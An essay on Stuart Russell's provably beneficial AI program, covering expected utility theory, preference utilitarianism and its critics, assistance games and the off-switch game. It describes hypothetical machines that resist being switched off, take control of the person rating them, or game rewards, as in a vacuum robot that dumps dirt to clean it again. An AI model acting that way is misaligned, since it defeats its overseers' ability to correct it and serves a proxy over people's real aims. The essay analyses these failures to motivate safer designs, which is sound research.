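# Preference utilitarianism in the provably beneficial AI program, and its critics

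## What does the provably beneficial AI program propose?

Provably beneficial AI is a computer science research program that Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has developed since about 2013. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine optimizes it. The objective might be checkmate for a chess program or the quickest drive for a route finder. This works for board games, but Russell argues that nobody can write down everything that matters in the wider world, and that a capable machine will pursue the stated objective at the expense of whatever its designers left out. He proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences, and which is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.

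If a machine's only task is to give people what they prefer, it matters a great deal what a preference is, whether people really have preferences, and what the machine should do when different people's preferences conflict. Philosophers and economists argued about these questions long before computers existed, often under the heading of utilitarianism. The program has inherited their arguments and their vocabulary.

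### Where the program came from

Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that they reached no firm conclusion. The program's technical origins date to 1997, when Russell and two Berkeley colleagues who studied flies and cockroaches considered training a simulated insect by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns whatever behavior earns it the most reward, but had no idea what reward to use. While walking to the supermarket, Russell noticed how the slope and broken paving changed his gait, and realized that they already had the behavior and needed to find the reward. In a 1998 paper he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from the behavior, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng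 published the first algorithms for it.

Russell came to the moral idea separately. He told Quanta Magazine that in 2014 he was on the Paris metro, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the way to a choir rehearsal, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". Some months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he combined the two ideas and concluded that a machine that did not know what people prefer could use something like inverse reinforcement learning to find out. He and his collaborators at Berkeley developed this into assistance games, in which a person and a machine share the person's payoff, but the machine does not know at the start what that payoff is.

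Between the metro and the finished theory, the goal changed from good experience to satisfied preferences. The two can conflict, since someone may prefer to learn a painful truth even if it makes their experience worse.

Russell heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He set out the full case for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Penguin reissued with an afterword in 2023. More than 1,300 universities use the textbook, which reached its fourth edition in 2020. In criticizing the standard model, Russell is therefore partly criticizing his own teaching, and he counts himself among the researchers who never examined the assumption.

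### Preferences, utility and utilitarianism

Preferring one outcome to another means ranking it higher. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The numbers don't have to represent money or selfish advantage. Russell (2019) points out in *Human Compatible* that utility theory also fits a person who wants only to reduce the suffering of others and lives in self-denial to do it.

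Few actions have a certain outcome, so the theory also needs expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell gives the example of catching a 2:15 p.m. flight from Paris to Rome. He could leave for the airport at 11:30 a.m. and run a small risk of missing the plane, or leave the day before and spend the night in the departure lounge. Suppose he assigns a utility of 100 to catching the flight after a short wait, 40 to catching it after a night in the lounge, and 0 to missing it. If the morning plan has a 95 percent chance of success, its expected utility is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95. Even if the cautious plan cannot fail, its expected utility is only 40. A rational traveler with these preferences therefore leaves in the morning.

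Utilitarianism is the moral view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counted equally. Preference utilitarianism is the version on which the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, added together. People confuse utilitarianism with expected utility because the names are similar. Expected utility is a standard for how one agent should pursue its own ends, whatever they are, while utilitarianism is a claim about what each of us owes to everybody. Many economists accept expected utility and reject utilitarianism.

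### The three principles

Russell sums up his proposal in three principles:

1. The machine has one objective, to maximize the realization of human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

He offers them to AI designers as a way of thinking about their work, not as laws for the machines to obey.

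A machine built on the first principle is, in Russell's phrase, "purely altruistic". It values its own survival only where that is useful to someone. For example, it might protect itself from damage because its owner would hate to pay for the repairs. Its altruism extends only to humans, so animals count to the extent that humans care about them. Russell relies on the second principle for safety, since a machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to ask permission or to let anyone switch it off.

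The third principle lets the machine learn, and it ties the word "preference" to something in the world. Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say that a preference exists if it would make no difference to any choice a person makes or might make. He defines behavior very broadly. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he includes inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he also included everything people have ever written or filmed, and the silence of someone annoyed by a question.

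The program distinguishes preferences from choices. Russell observes that a chess player loses because of a mistake, and a machine that took every move as rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Similarly, suppose an official demands bribes because his salary will not put his children through university. A machine watching him should infer that he badly wants his children educated, and should look for ways to help that do not harm other people. To infer what either person wants, the machine needs a theory of how people's actions fall short of, or distort, what they want, and behavior alone does not supply that theory.

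### Two films of a life

*Human Compatible* uses a thought experiment to explain what a preference is, as distinct from a choice. A person watches two films, each showing a future life they might lead, in enough breadth and detail to amount to a virtual experience of it. Russell supposes that the person could then say which life is better, or that the two are equally good. He calls that judgment a preference, and it covers everything the person cares about, however far in the future.

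This is very different from a choice in a shop. Economists and product designers already elicit preferences by offering people options. A car maker, for example, varies the paint, seats and cup holders to work out what each is worth to the buyer. The method assumes that people immediately know how much they value each option, which is roughly true for a cup holder but not for a career. Choices in a shop also reflect what people believe, not just what they want. Russell imagines a traveler who stops at a gas station in the desert and asks for coffee. She needs perking up and wrongly assumes the station has some, but tea or cola might have pleased her equally. Her request is good evidence about her preferences, but she may not care much about coffee itself.

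In conference slides, Russell (2017) describes a reward signal, the rating a person gives a learning machine to show approval, as a human action that provides information about the true reward. A clever machine whose goal was high ratings could do well by taking control of the person who gives them, but a machine that treats ratings only as evidence would gain nothing by tampering with them and would lose information.

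Russell acknowledges that nobody can run the two-films test. Real people choose between "librarian" and "coal miner" based on a few facts, and each label covers a vast range of possible lives. His later paper *If We Succeed* allows for this by describing a person's objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability.

The new wording also fixes a flaw in the films. A mother may care a great deal about what happens to her children after she dies, which a film of her own life would not show. A film of the complete future would show it, but the viewer would then have to judge a whole history of the world, which is much harder than judging a life.

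Russell calls it "quite reasonable" to suppose that adults have roughly consistent preferences of this kind. He cites no experiment in support, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle the matter, since the test is impossible to carry out. His fallback is that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when someone describes it to them in detail, which he says is enough to keep machines from causing a catastrophe. This is much easier to believe, and a critic could accept it while rejecting all the rest. But a machine could infer from it only that people do not want to go extinct, and not how a particular person weighs ambition against family.

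### Why "preferences" and not "values"

The commonest objection Russell meets is some form of "Whose values are you going to put in?" His answer in *Human Compatible* is partly about words. In ordinary speech, values are what people consult when they face a moral dilemma. In economics and AI, value means roughly the same as utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell wants the technical sense, and so he talks of preferences, a term that he thinks carries fewer preconceptions about morality. (He does not always keep to this. In the abstract of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence: A Binary Approach*, it is "human values" that our behavior reveals.)

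Russell wants designers to stop putting values into machines, because they are likely to get them wrong and the error could be disastrous. Instead, the machine should learn to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer, and should treat its predictions as uncertain. That could require billions of models, which he does not consider excessive, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote. The machine does not adopt the preferences it learns. A robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there, but will cook it for the neighbors if they borrow the robot for a dinner party. Russell also denies that the aim is to equip machines to solve moral dilemmas. He says the survival of the human race is not a dilemma, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides.

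This seems to me a fair answer to the charge that one computer scientist is imposing his outlook on humanity, and to similar arguments about "Western values".

*(Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "As a reply to the charge that one computer scientist is imposing his outlook on humanity, this is a fair answer.")*

It answers the worry behind the charge less well. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema Magazine*, had written that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell's response that nobody he knows in the field believes in one universal set of values to install. Russell argues that even a simple utilitarian AI that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would respect plurality. It would follow Chinese people's preferences when its action affected only them, and would do the same for Americans.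 An action that affected both groups would require trade-offs, as it would if the UN or God were choosing.

That is true, but adding up utilities is only one way to make a trade-off, and choosing it means taking a moral position. Russell takes another in the same exchange. If someone's religion requires killing you, he says, your right to life always wins, which limits the weight anyone should give to deeply held belief. Few readers will disagree, but this limit comes from a judgment about rights, not from counting preferences. Combining the preferences of several people therefore requires Russell to take moral positions, even if he stays neutral about what each person wants.

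### What "provably" means

Russell calls the phrase "provably beneficial" an aspiration rather than a promise. A proof only draws out what its axioms already contain, so a theorem about machines is only as good as its assumptions about machines and people. Engineers calculate the forces in a structure as if its beams were perfectly rigid. No real beam is, but the calculation works as long as the beams bend only a little. Under heavy compression, a slight bend can lead to more bending and then collapse, so engineers have to drop the assumption and start again. In computer security, attackers have got around provably secure systems by listening to the keyboard, because the proofs treated the computer as purely digital. Russell sees a similar danger in AI, where a program that cannot rewrite its own code might persuade a human to do it.

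Russell's statements of the theorem he hopes for differ in strength. In his 2017 slides, the human is "provably better off with the robot". *Human Compatible* sets a higher target. With very high probability, the machine's behavior should come very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve, however intelligent its components become. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* reports a weaker result as established. Under certain assumptions about the machine's initial beliefs, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to humans, meaning that on average they are no worse off with it.

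Many of these results assume a rational human. Russell compares this to assuming a rigid beam, but says it is probably much worse because people are not even close to rational. Some insights still hold when human behavior is somewhat random, but he does not know how much holds given the complexities of real people. He does not expect to do without the assumption that people care about what happens, meaning that they have roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences about the future. Without such preferences, he says, "beneficial" has no meaning. The program's theorems cannot support this assumption because they all rely on it.

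### The questions critics press

Much of the criticism concerns the idea that a ranking of future lives can capture what a person values. Philosophers ask whether some goods can't be compared and whether some reasons have nothing to do with preference. Psychologists find that people judge an episode differently while it is happening than when they look back on it, so it is unclear which judgment should count. Preferences also change, sometimes under the influence of the machine that is supposed to serve them. Russell himself asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

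Applying the program to more than one person raises the questions of whether it amounts to preference utilitarianism and whether John Harsanyi, the economist whose theorem Russell cites, gave good reasons for adding preferences together. Adding them requires a common scale, and it is disputed whether one person's gain can be measured against another's loss. It also requires a rule about which preferences to count, since some people want others to suffer and many more want to be better off than their neighbors. Political scientists can object that societies settle such conflicts through law, argument and votes, and that a calculation, however accurate, has no authority to replace them.

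The first principle may also be mistaken. Under the second principle, the machine is uncertain about what people prefer, but its designers have made it certain that human preferences are what matter. The second principle doesn't cover doubts about that claim, which a person might have out of concern for animals or people not yet born.

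## How did AI come to define rational action as maximizing utility?

AI researchers took the idea that a rational agent maximizes expected utility from economists and statisticians, who had inherited it from seventeenth-century writers on gambling. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell begins much earlier, with Aristotle's remark that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". In Aristotle's example, a doctor asks only how to heal the patient, not whether to. Russell uses this to define rational action as action that one can expect to achieve one's objectives.

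Aristotle would probably have called this definition incomplete. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he uses a word usually translated as "cleverness" for skill at reaching any goal, and reserves "practical wisdom" for people whose goals are good. The tradition that leads to AI is about cleverness in this sense and leaves the goals to the agent.

### Expected value and Bernoulli's objection

Aristotle had no method for weighing a small chance of a large gain against a good chance of a small one. Mathematicians found one in the 1650s while working out fair prices for bets. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens published the first treatise on the method in 1657. Huygens imagined a player who hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other and lets someone else choose a hand. The choice is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 =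 5 shillings.

Five years later, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole (1662), in their *Logic*, applied the same arithmetic to everyday conduct. They thought people go wrong by considering only how good or bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. One princess had heard of people crushed by a falling roof, and refused to enter any house until someone had inspected the roof. Other people panic at thunder, although lightning kills perhaps one person in two million. To show how to weigh value and likelihood together, the *Logic* describes a game in which ten players stake a crown each and one takes everything. Each player stands to win nine crowns or lose one, but is nine times as likely to lose as to win. The expected gain is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the game is fair.

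Huygens valued an outcome by the amount of money it paid. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected that the same sum matters more to some people than to others. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that was equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected payoff was 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

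Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing a gamble by the average benefit its outcomes bring to the person, rather than the average amount of money. He assumed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already has. If x is wealth, y is benefit and b is a constant, then dy = b dx/x, so benefit grows with the logarithm of wealth. Going from 100 ducats to 200 is then worth as much to a person as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

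In Bernoulli's own example, two players who own 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even bet. Each will end with either 50 ducats or 150, so the bet leaves their average wealth at 100 but lowers their average benefit. The average of log 50 and log 150 is the logarithm of about 86.6, the square root of 50 × 150, so accepting the bet is as bad for a player as simply losing more than 13 ducats. For a player who starts with 200 ducats and stakes the same 50, the equivalent loss is only a little over 6.

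The theory also accounts for insurance. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer asks 800 rubles to cover them, though the average loss is 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should pay if he has less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and that an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles should sell at that price.

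Daniel Bernoulli was responding to a puzzle from his cousin Nicolaus, later known as the St. Petersburg paradox. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Because the prize doubles each time its probability halves, each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected payoff, and the total is infinite. Yet nobody sensible would pay even 20 ducats to play. By Bernoulli's formula, the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten and about six to someone who owns a thousand. Nicolaus preferred to adjust the probabilities, on the grounds that sensible people treat very unlikely events as impossible, but Daniel's method of adjusting the values became standard.

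Bernoulli's logarithm was only a rule of thumb. He mentions an exception, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and so values that sum more than a poorer man would. His lasting change was to make the worth of an outcome depend on the person.

### From pleasure to an index of choice

Bernoulli wrote in Latin and called this personal worth *emolumentum*. The English version translates it as "utility", though the philosopher John Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that "benefit" or "wellbeing" would be better. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, used "utility" to mean a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. By the late nineteenth century, economists were using it to mean the pleasure itself, as a quantity that science might one day measure. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) imagined a "hedonimeter",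 a machine that would record how much pleasure a person felt from moment to moment. Colander (2007) reports in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility* that Edgeworth expected developments in "physio-psychology" to make it possible.

Economists then discovered that they could explain what people buy without measuring pleasure. From about 1900, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto worked from a consumer's ranking of combinations of goods. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, any three numbers in descending order will represent the ranking, whether 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. In 1938, Paul Samuelson tried to avoid any reference to the consumer's mind. In his theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. The theory requires only that the shopper's choices not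 contradict one another.

This changed what it means to maximize utility. If utility is pleasure, whether people choose what gives them the most of it is a question psychologists could investigate. If utility is a set of numbers that represents a person's preferences, then, as Broome points out, those preferences maximize utility by definition.

A serious limitation of the new utility was that ranks cannot be averaged. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water can have either coffee or a coin toss between tea and water. If the utilities are 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 2, the same as coffee. If they are 100, 2 and 1, it averages 50.5, far more than coffee. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking, so the ranking does not determine whether to take the coffee or the toss. Bernoulli's theory required averaging utilities, so a ranking was not enough. By the early 1940s,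 Moscati writes, few economists still supported the theory.

### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In many games a player does best to act at random so that opponents cannot guess the next move, and a theory of such games has to put a value on gambles. Their solution was to start from a person's preferences among lotteries, and not just among sure outcomes. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, gives the axioms in their modern form. For any lotteries L, M and N:

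1. **Ordering.** The person either prefers one of L and M to the other or is indifferent between them. If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
2. **Continuity.** If L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M.
3. **Independence.** Take any probability q above 0 and below 1. L is at least as good as M if and only if a q chance of L, and otherwise N, is at least as good as a q chance of M, and otherwise N.

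The continuity axiom rules out infinite values. Arnauld and Nicole ended the *Logic* by arguing that the slightest improvement in one's chance of salvation is worth more than all the goods of this world. Someone who believed this would violate the axiom, because they would prefer any chance of salvation, however small, to any worldly good.

The theorem relies most on the independence axiom. If I prefer tea to coffee, I should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water, because the water is the same in both and I will get only one drink. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state this axiom explicitly, but other economists and mathematicians did in the early 1950s.

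The theorem is that if a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery that gives outcomes c₁, c₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is p₁u(c₁) + p₂u(c₂) + … The function is unique except for its zero and its unit. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, represents the same preferences, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit represents the same temperatures.

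The axioms also give a way to measure utility. Suppose A is the best outcome and C the worst, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. For any outcome B in between, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The two must have equal utility, so u(B) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The 40 that Russell's airline traveler assigned to a night in the departure lounge therefore means that the traveler is indifferent between that night and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the short wait and a 60 percent chance of missing the plane.

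### What does not follow from the theorem

The traveler need not calculate anything. The lounge gets a utility of 40 because of how the traveler ranks gambles, not the other way around.

It also doesn't follow that 40 measures how well off the traveler would be in the lounge. A traveler who finds the lounge tolerable and is indifferent to risk could accept it at the same odds, and so get the same number, as one who finds it wretched but hates gambling with the flight. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point formally in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. One could square every utility on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and describe the same person as maximizing the expected value of the square root. The original scale is more convenient, but Arrow saw no special ethical significance in it.

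Throughout the 1950s, economists argued about whether a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function u measures strength of preference. Mongin explains that most theorists came to reject this view because preferences among lotteries contain no information about strength of preference unless one adds an axiom to that effect, and a scale built from the added axiom need not agree with u. Suppose a person prefers an even chance of the best or the worst of three outcomes to the middle one for certain. The step in utility from middle to best is then larger than the step from worst to middle on every permissible scale, but it does not follow that the person cares more about the larger step. John Harsanyi was the most prominent dissenter, and his case for adding up people's preferences depends on u measuring their strength. Learning a person's u would let a machine choose which risks to take on that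 person's behalf, but might not reveal how much any of the outcomes would benefit them.

### Savage's probabilities and Simon's dissent

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in roulette. A doctor deciding whether to operate has no such figures. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to work out a person's degrees of belief from their choices among bets. Suppose someone cares how a coin lands only because of the prizes, and doesn't mind which of two unequal prizes goes with heads and which with tails. That person must think heads and tails equally likely. An observer can use such bets to measure how much the person values other things, and then use those values to measure the person's other degrees of belief. Few people noticed Ramsey's method at the time.

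The statistician Leonard Savage gave a full theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), in which a person chooses among acts whose results depend on the true state of the world. If the person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a definite probability for every event and a utility for every result. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same result whenever it rains, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg each devised choices in which many people violate such axioms, which raises the question of whether anyone is obliged to obey them.

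Beliefs can be separated cleanly from desires here only because Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same whatever the state of the world. But an umbrella is worth more when it rains, so if someone bets on rain to win an umbrella, an observer cannot tell from the bet alone how likely they think rain is.

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who also helped to found AI, made the more practical objection that the theory describes a chooser who can list every option, foresee its consequences and rank them all, which no person or computer can do for most decisions. In papers published in 1955 and 1956, he proposed that people "satisfice". They decide what would be good enough, look at options one at a time and take the first that qualifies. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and waits for an offer that meets it, rather than trying to compute the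 best price obtainable from all future buyers. The seller may raise the price if offers come easily and will lower it if none come.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that this is still maximization if the effort of searching is taken into account. But working out the best time to stop searching is itself a decision problem, often harder than the original one.

### How the ideas reached AI

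Early AI was closer to Simon's approach than to Savage's. In 1957 Simon and Allen Newell, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, built the General Problem Solver, which compared its current situation with a goal, picked out a difference and searched for an operation that would reduce it. If the program could not yet apply that operation, applying it became a new goal. This method resembles Aristotle's description of working backward from an end to the means.

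A goal in such a program is a test that a situation either passes or fails. In terms of utility, every situation that passes gets 1 and every other gets 0. That is enough to prove a theorem, but it gives no guidance when no plan is certain to work, when two goals conflict, or when a goal isn't worth what it takes to achieve it.

Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull addressed these cases in a 1977 paper subtitled *The Hungry Monkey*. In a standard exercise for planning researchers, a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. Feldman and Sproull gave the planner a utility function so that it could weigh each strategy's reliability and effort against the value of the bananas. The planner also used the function to decide how much planning was worthwhile and whether to check its facts before acting.

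Mainstream AI adopted probability before utility. Russell recounts that some of the rule-based expert systems of the time handled uncertainty with improvised arithmetic, until Judea Pearl and others developed Bayesian networks. These diagrams show which facts bear on which, and they make it practical to calculate with many probabilities at once. In a 1988 survey, Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion argued that AI should adopt the rest of decision theory too. They described influence diagrams, which add a person's possible decisions and utilities to a network of probabilities so that a program can recommend an action as well as a diagnosis.

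The older goal-based programs seemed different in kind from programs that maximized utility. Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle connected the two in 1991 by defining goals in terms of preferences. On their definition, an agent has a goal if it prefers outcomes where the goal holds to outcomes where it does not, other things being equal. A goal is then a partial description of someone's preferences, and goals can conflict in the same ordinary way that a person can want both a large house and a small mortgage.

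Russell and Eric Wefald took up Simon's complaint in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treated thinking as one more action, which uses time but helps if it leads the program to a better choice. Suppose a chess program's favored move has a utility of 0.6, and another second of search has a 10 percent chance of finding a move with a utility of 0.8. The expected gain from that search is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the program should keep thinking only if losing the second reduces utility by less than that. Calculating this exactly could take longer than the search, so Russell and Wefald estimated it roughly, looking only one step of thought ahead. This makes Simon's problem manageable but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to decide that the estimates are good enough.

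By 1995, Russell and Norvig could organize a textbook on the whole field around a single idea, the rational agent. Such an agent takes the action it expects to do best by a performance measure that its designer chooses, given what it has perceived and what it already knows.

Reinforcement learning made the arrangement especially clear. At each step the machine receives a number, the reward, and it learns to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 now, so the machine will wait for it instead of taking 7 immediately. Economists and operations researchers had studied such problems since the 1950s, but their methods could typically handle at most a million possible situations. Russell notes that reinforcement learning can handle backgammon,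 with about 10¹⁹ positions, and Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numbers from preferences, whereas a designer of a reinforcement learning system starts with the numbers and obtains behavior from them. Their theorem guarantees that a person with orderly preferences has a utility function, but it gives no reason to think that the function a programmer writes represents anyone's preferences. The axioms also do not imply that the value of a whole future is a discounted sum of the values of its moments. That is a further assumption, which makes the problem easier to solve.

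### Is the "standard model" a fair description?

In his 2020 slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell argues that AI researchers borrowed their definition of intelligence from people without noticing that its meaning had changed. People count as intelligent if their actions are likely to get them what they want. Researchers applied this standard to machines, and so tried to build machines that are good at achieving the machines' own goals. Russell would call a machine beneficial only if its actions are likely to achieve *our* goals.

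He thinks the standard suits people because they, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own ends. This is a moral claim, which expected utility theory neither supports nor depends on. The theory's axioms apply in the same way to a person, a company or a thermostat. That generality made the theory easy to bring into computer science, and it is also why the move raised no alarm.

Russell coined the term "standard model" for the result. He used it in *Human Compatible* and in the fourth edition of the textbook, and in the 2020 slides he extended it to control theory, statistics, operations research and economics. The extension is reasonable, because control theorists minimize a cost, statisticians minimize an expected loss and operations researchers maximize a reward, and in each case someone normally specifies the quantity before the optimization begins.

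But the label "standard model" covers both systems built by optimization and systems that plan how to reach a goal. Engineers optimize a spam filter by adjusting it until it makes few errors on sample emails, but once installed, it sorts mail without pursuing any goal. Russell's fear that a machine will resist interference applies only to programs that plan their way to a goal. His own survey of progress "within the standard model" includes Google's Knowledge Graph, a store of 500 billion facts for answering search queries, and software that checks chip designs. Neither acts on the world to bring about an objective.

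The history is also less uniform than the label "standard model" suggests. An influence diagram for a medical decision can use the patient's own utilities, in which case the machine is already working out how to achieve a person's objectives. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr treated those utilities as uncertain. Their program chose which questions to ask the patient by how much the answers would improve the decision. Russell calls uncertainty about objectives "surprisingly understudied", which is fair. His claim in the same essay that almost all current AI systems are developed within the standard model is harder to defend, unless "standard model" means only that their builders optimized something.

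Developers train today's chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, so nobody has to write down what a good answer is. In the usual method, a second program learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the chatbot to score as high as it can on the predictions. The objective comes from human preferences, but it usually stays fixed while the chatbot trains on it.

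## Why did the program replace fixed objectives with uncertain ones, and what follows?

A machine that optimizes an incomplete objective will sacrifice any amount of what the objective omits for a small gain in what it includes. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a household robot with hungry children to feed and an empty fridge. The robot cooks the family cat because its objective includes nutrition but not the family's love for the cat.

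Nothing has malfunctioned in such a case. Suppose a route planner scores routes only by travel time. Safety has a weight of zero, so the planner will accept any added danger to save one second. A better planner does more damage because it finds more ways to make that trade. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

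Designers could patch each omission as they discover it, if the machine lets them. But a robot cannot complete its task once it is switched off, so almost any fixed objective gives it a reason to keep people from doing that. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." His second principle, that the machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer, is meant to remove that reason.

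### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later papers call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the person and a set Aᴿ of actions for the machine
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
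- a set Θ of possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the person prefers
- a payoff R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which is the same for both players
- a prior P₀, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ, and which both players know
- a discount factor γ, as in reinforcement learning

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. Both try to maximize the expected discounted sum of the payoffs, although the machine never observes the payoffs.

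The idea of letting chance pick θ comes from John Harsanyi. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that it converts ignorance about the rules of a game into ordinary uncertainty about a chance move. This method requires somebody to supply a prior.

Plain inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, but someone who knows that a helper is learning from her may do better to teach it. In the game, the person teaches and the machine learns because they share a payoff, although the game's definition requires neither.

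### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a small game, which Russell retells in *Human Compatible* with players called Harriet and Robbie. Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Robbie knows only that θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Harriet moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees what she made and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

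Suppose θ is 0.49, so Harriet very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own move, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. Robbie concludes that she likes staples and makes 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, her own move is worth only 1.00, but Robbie infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.00. The total is then 51.00, so she gains 4.08 by giving up 0.02 at the start.

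Harriet should signal with one of each whenever the resulting total, 51, is higher than the alternatives. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), which exceeds 51 when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, which exceeds 51 when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values she makes one of each. If Robbie knows this policy, his best replies stay the same, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

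The same paper tests teaching on a larger problem, in which a simulated person steers a robot around a grid and the robot must then seek the rewards on its own. An expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other squares. A teacher also visits other good squares. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had learned from the teacher did better by every measure. A machine that assumes its users are just doing the task will therefore misread those who are trying to help it learn.

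### The off switch

The program's best-known result concerns whether a machine will let someone switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that could take an action with utility U to a person. Only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

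A rational person lets the robot go ahead if U is 0 or more and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same is true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected utility of waiting, and the right side is the expected utility of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

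For example, suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Acting at once yields ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the person stops the robot in the bad case. A robot that is sure U is +10 gains nothing by waiting if the person never makes a mistake. If she might stop it by mistake, waiting lowers its expected payoff.

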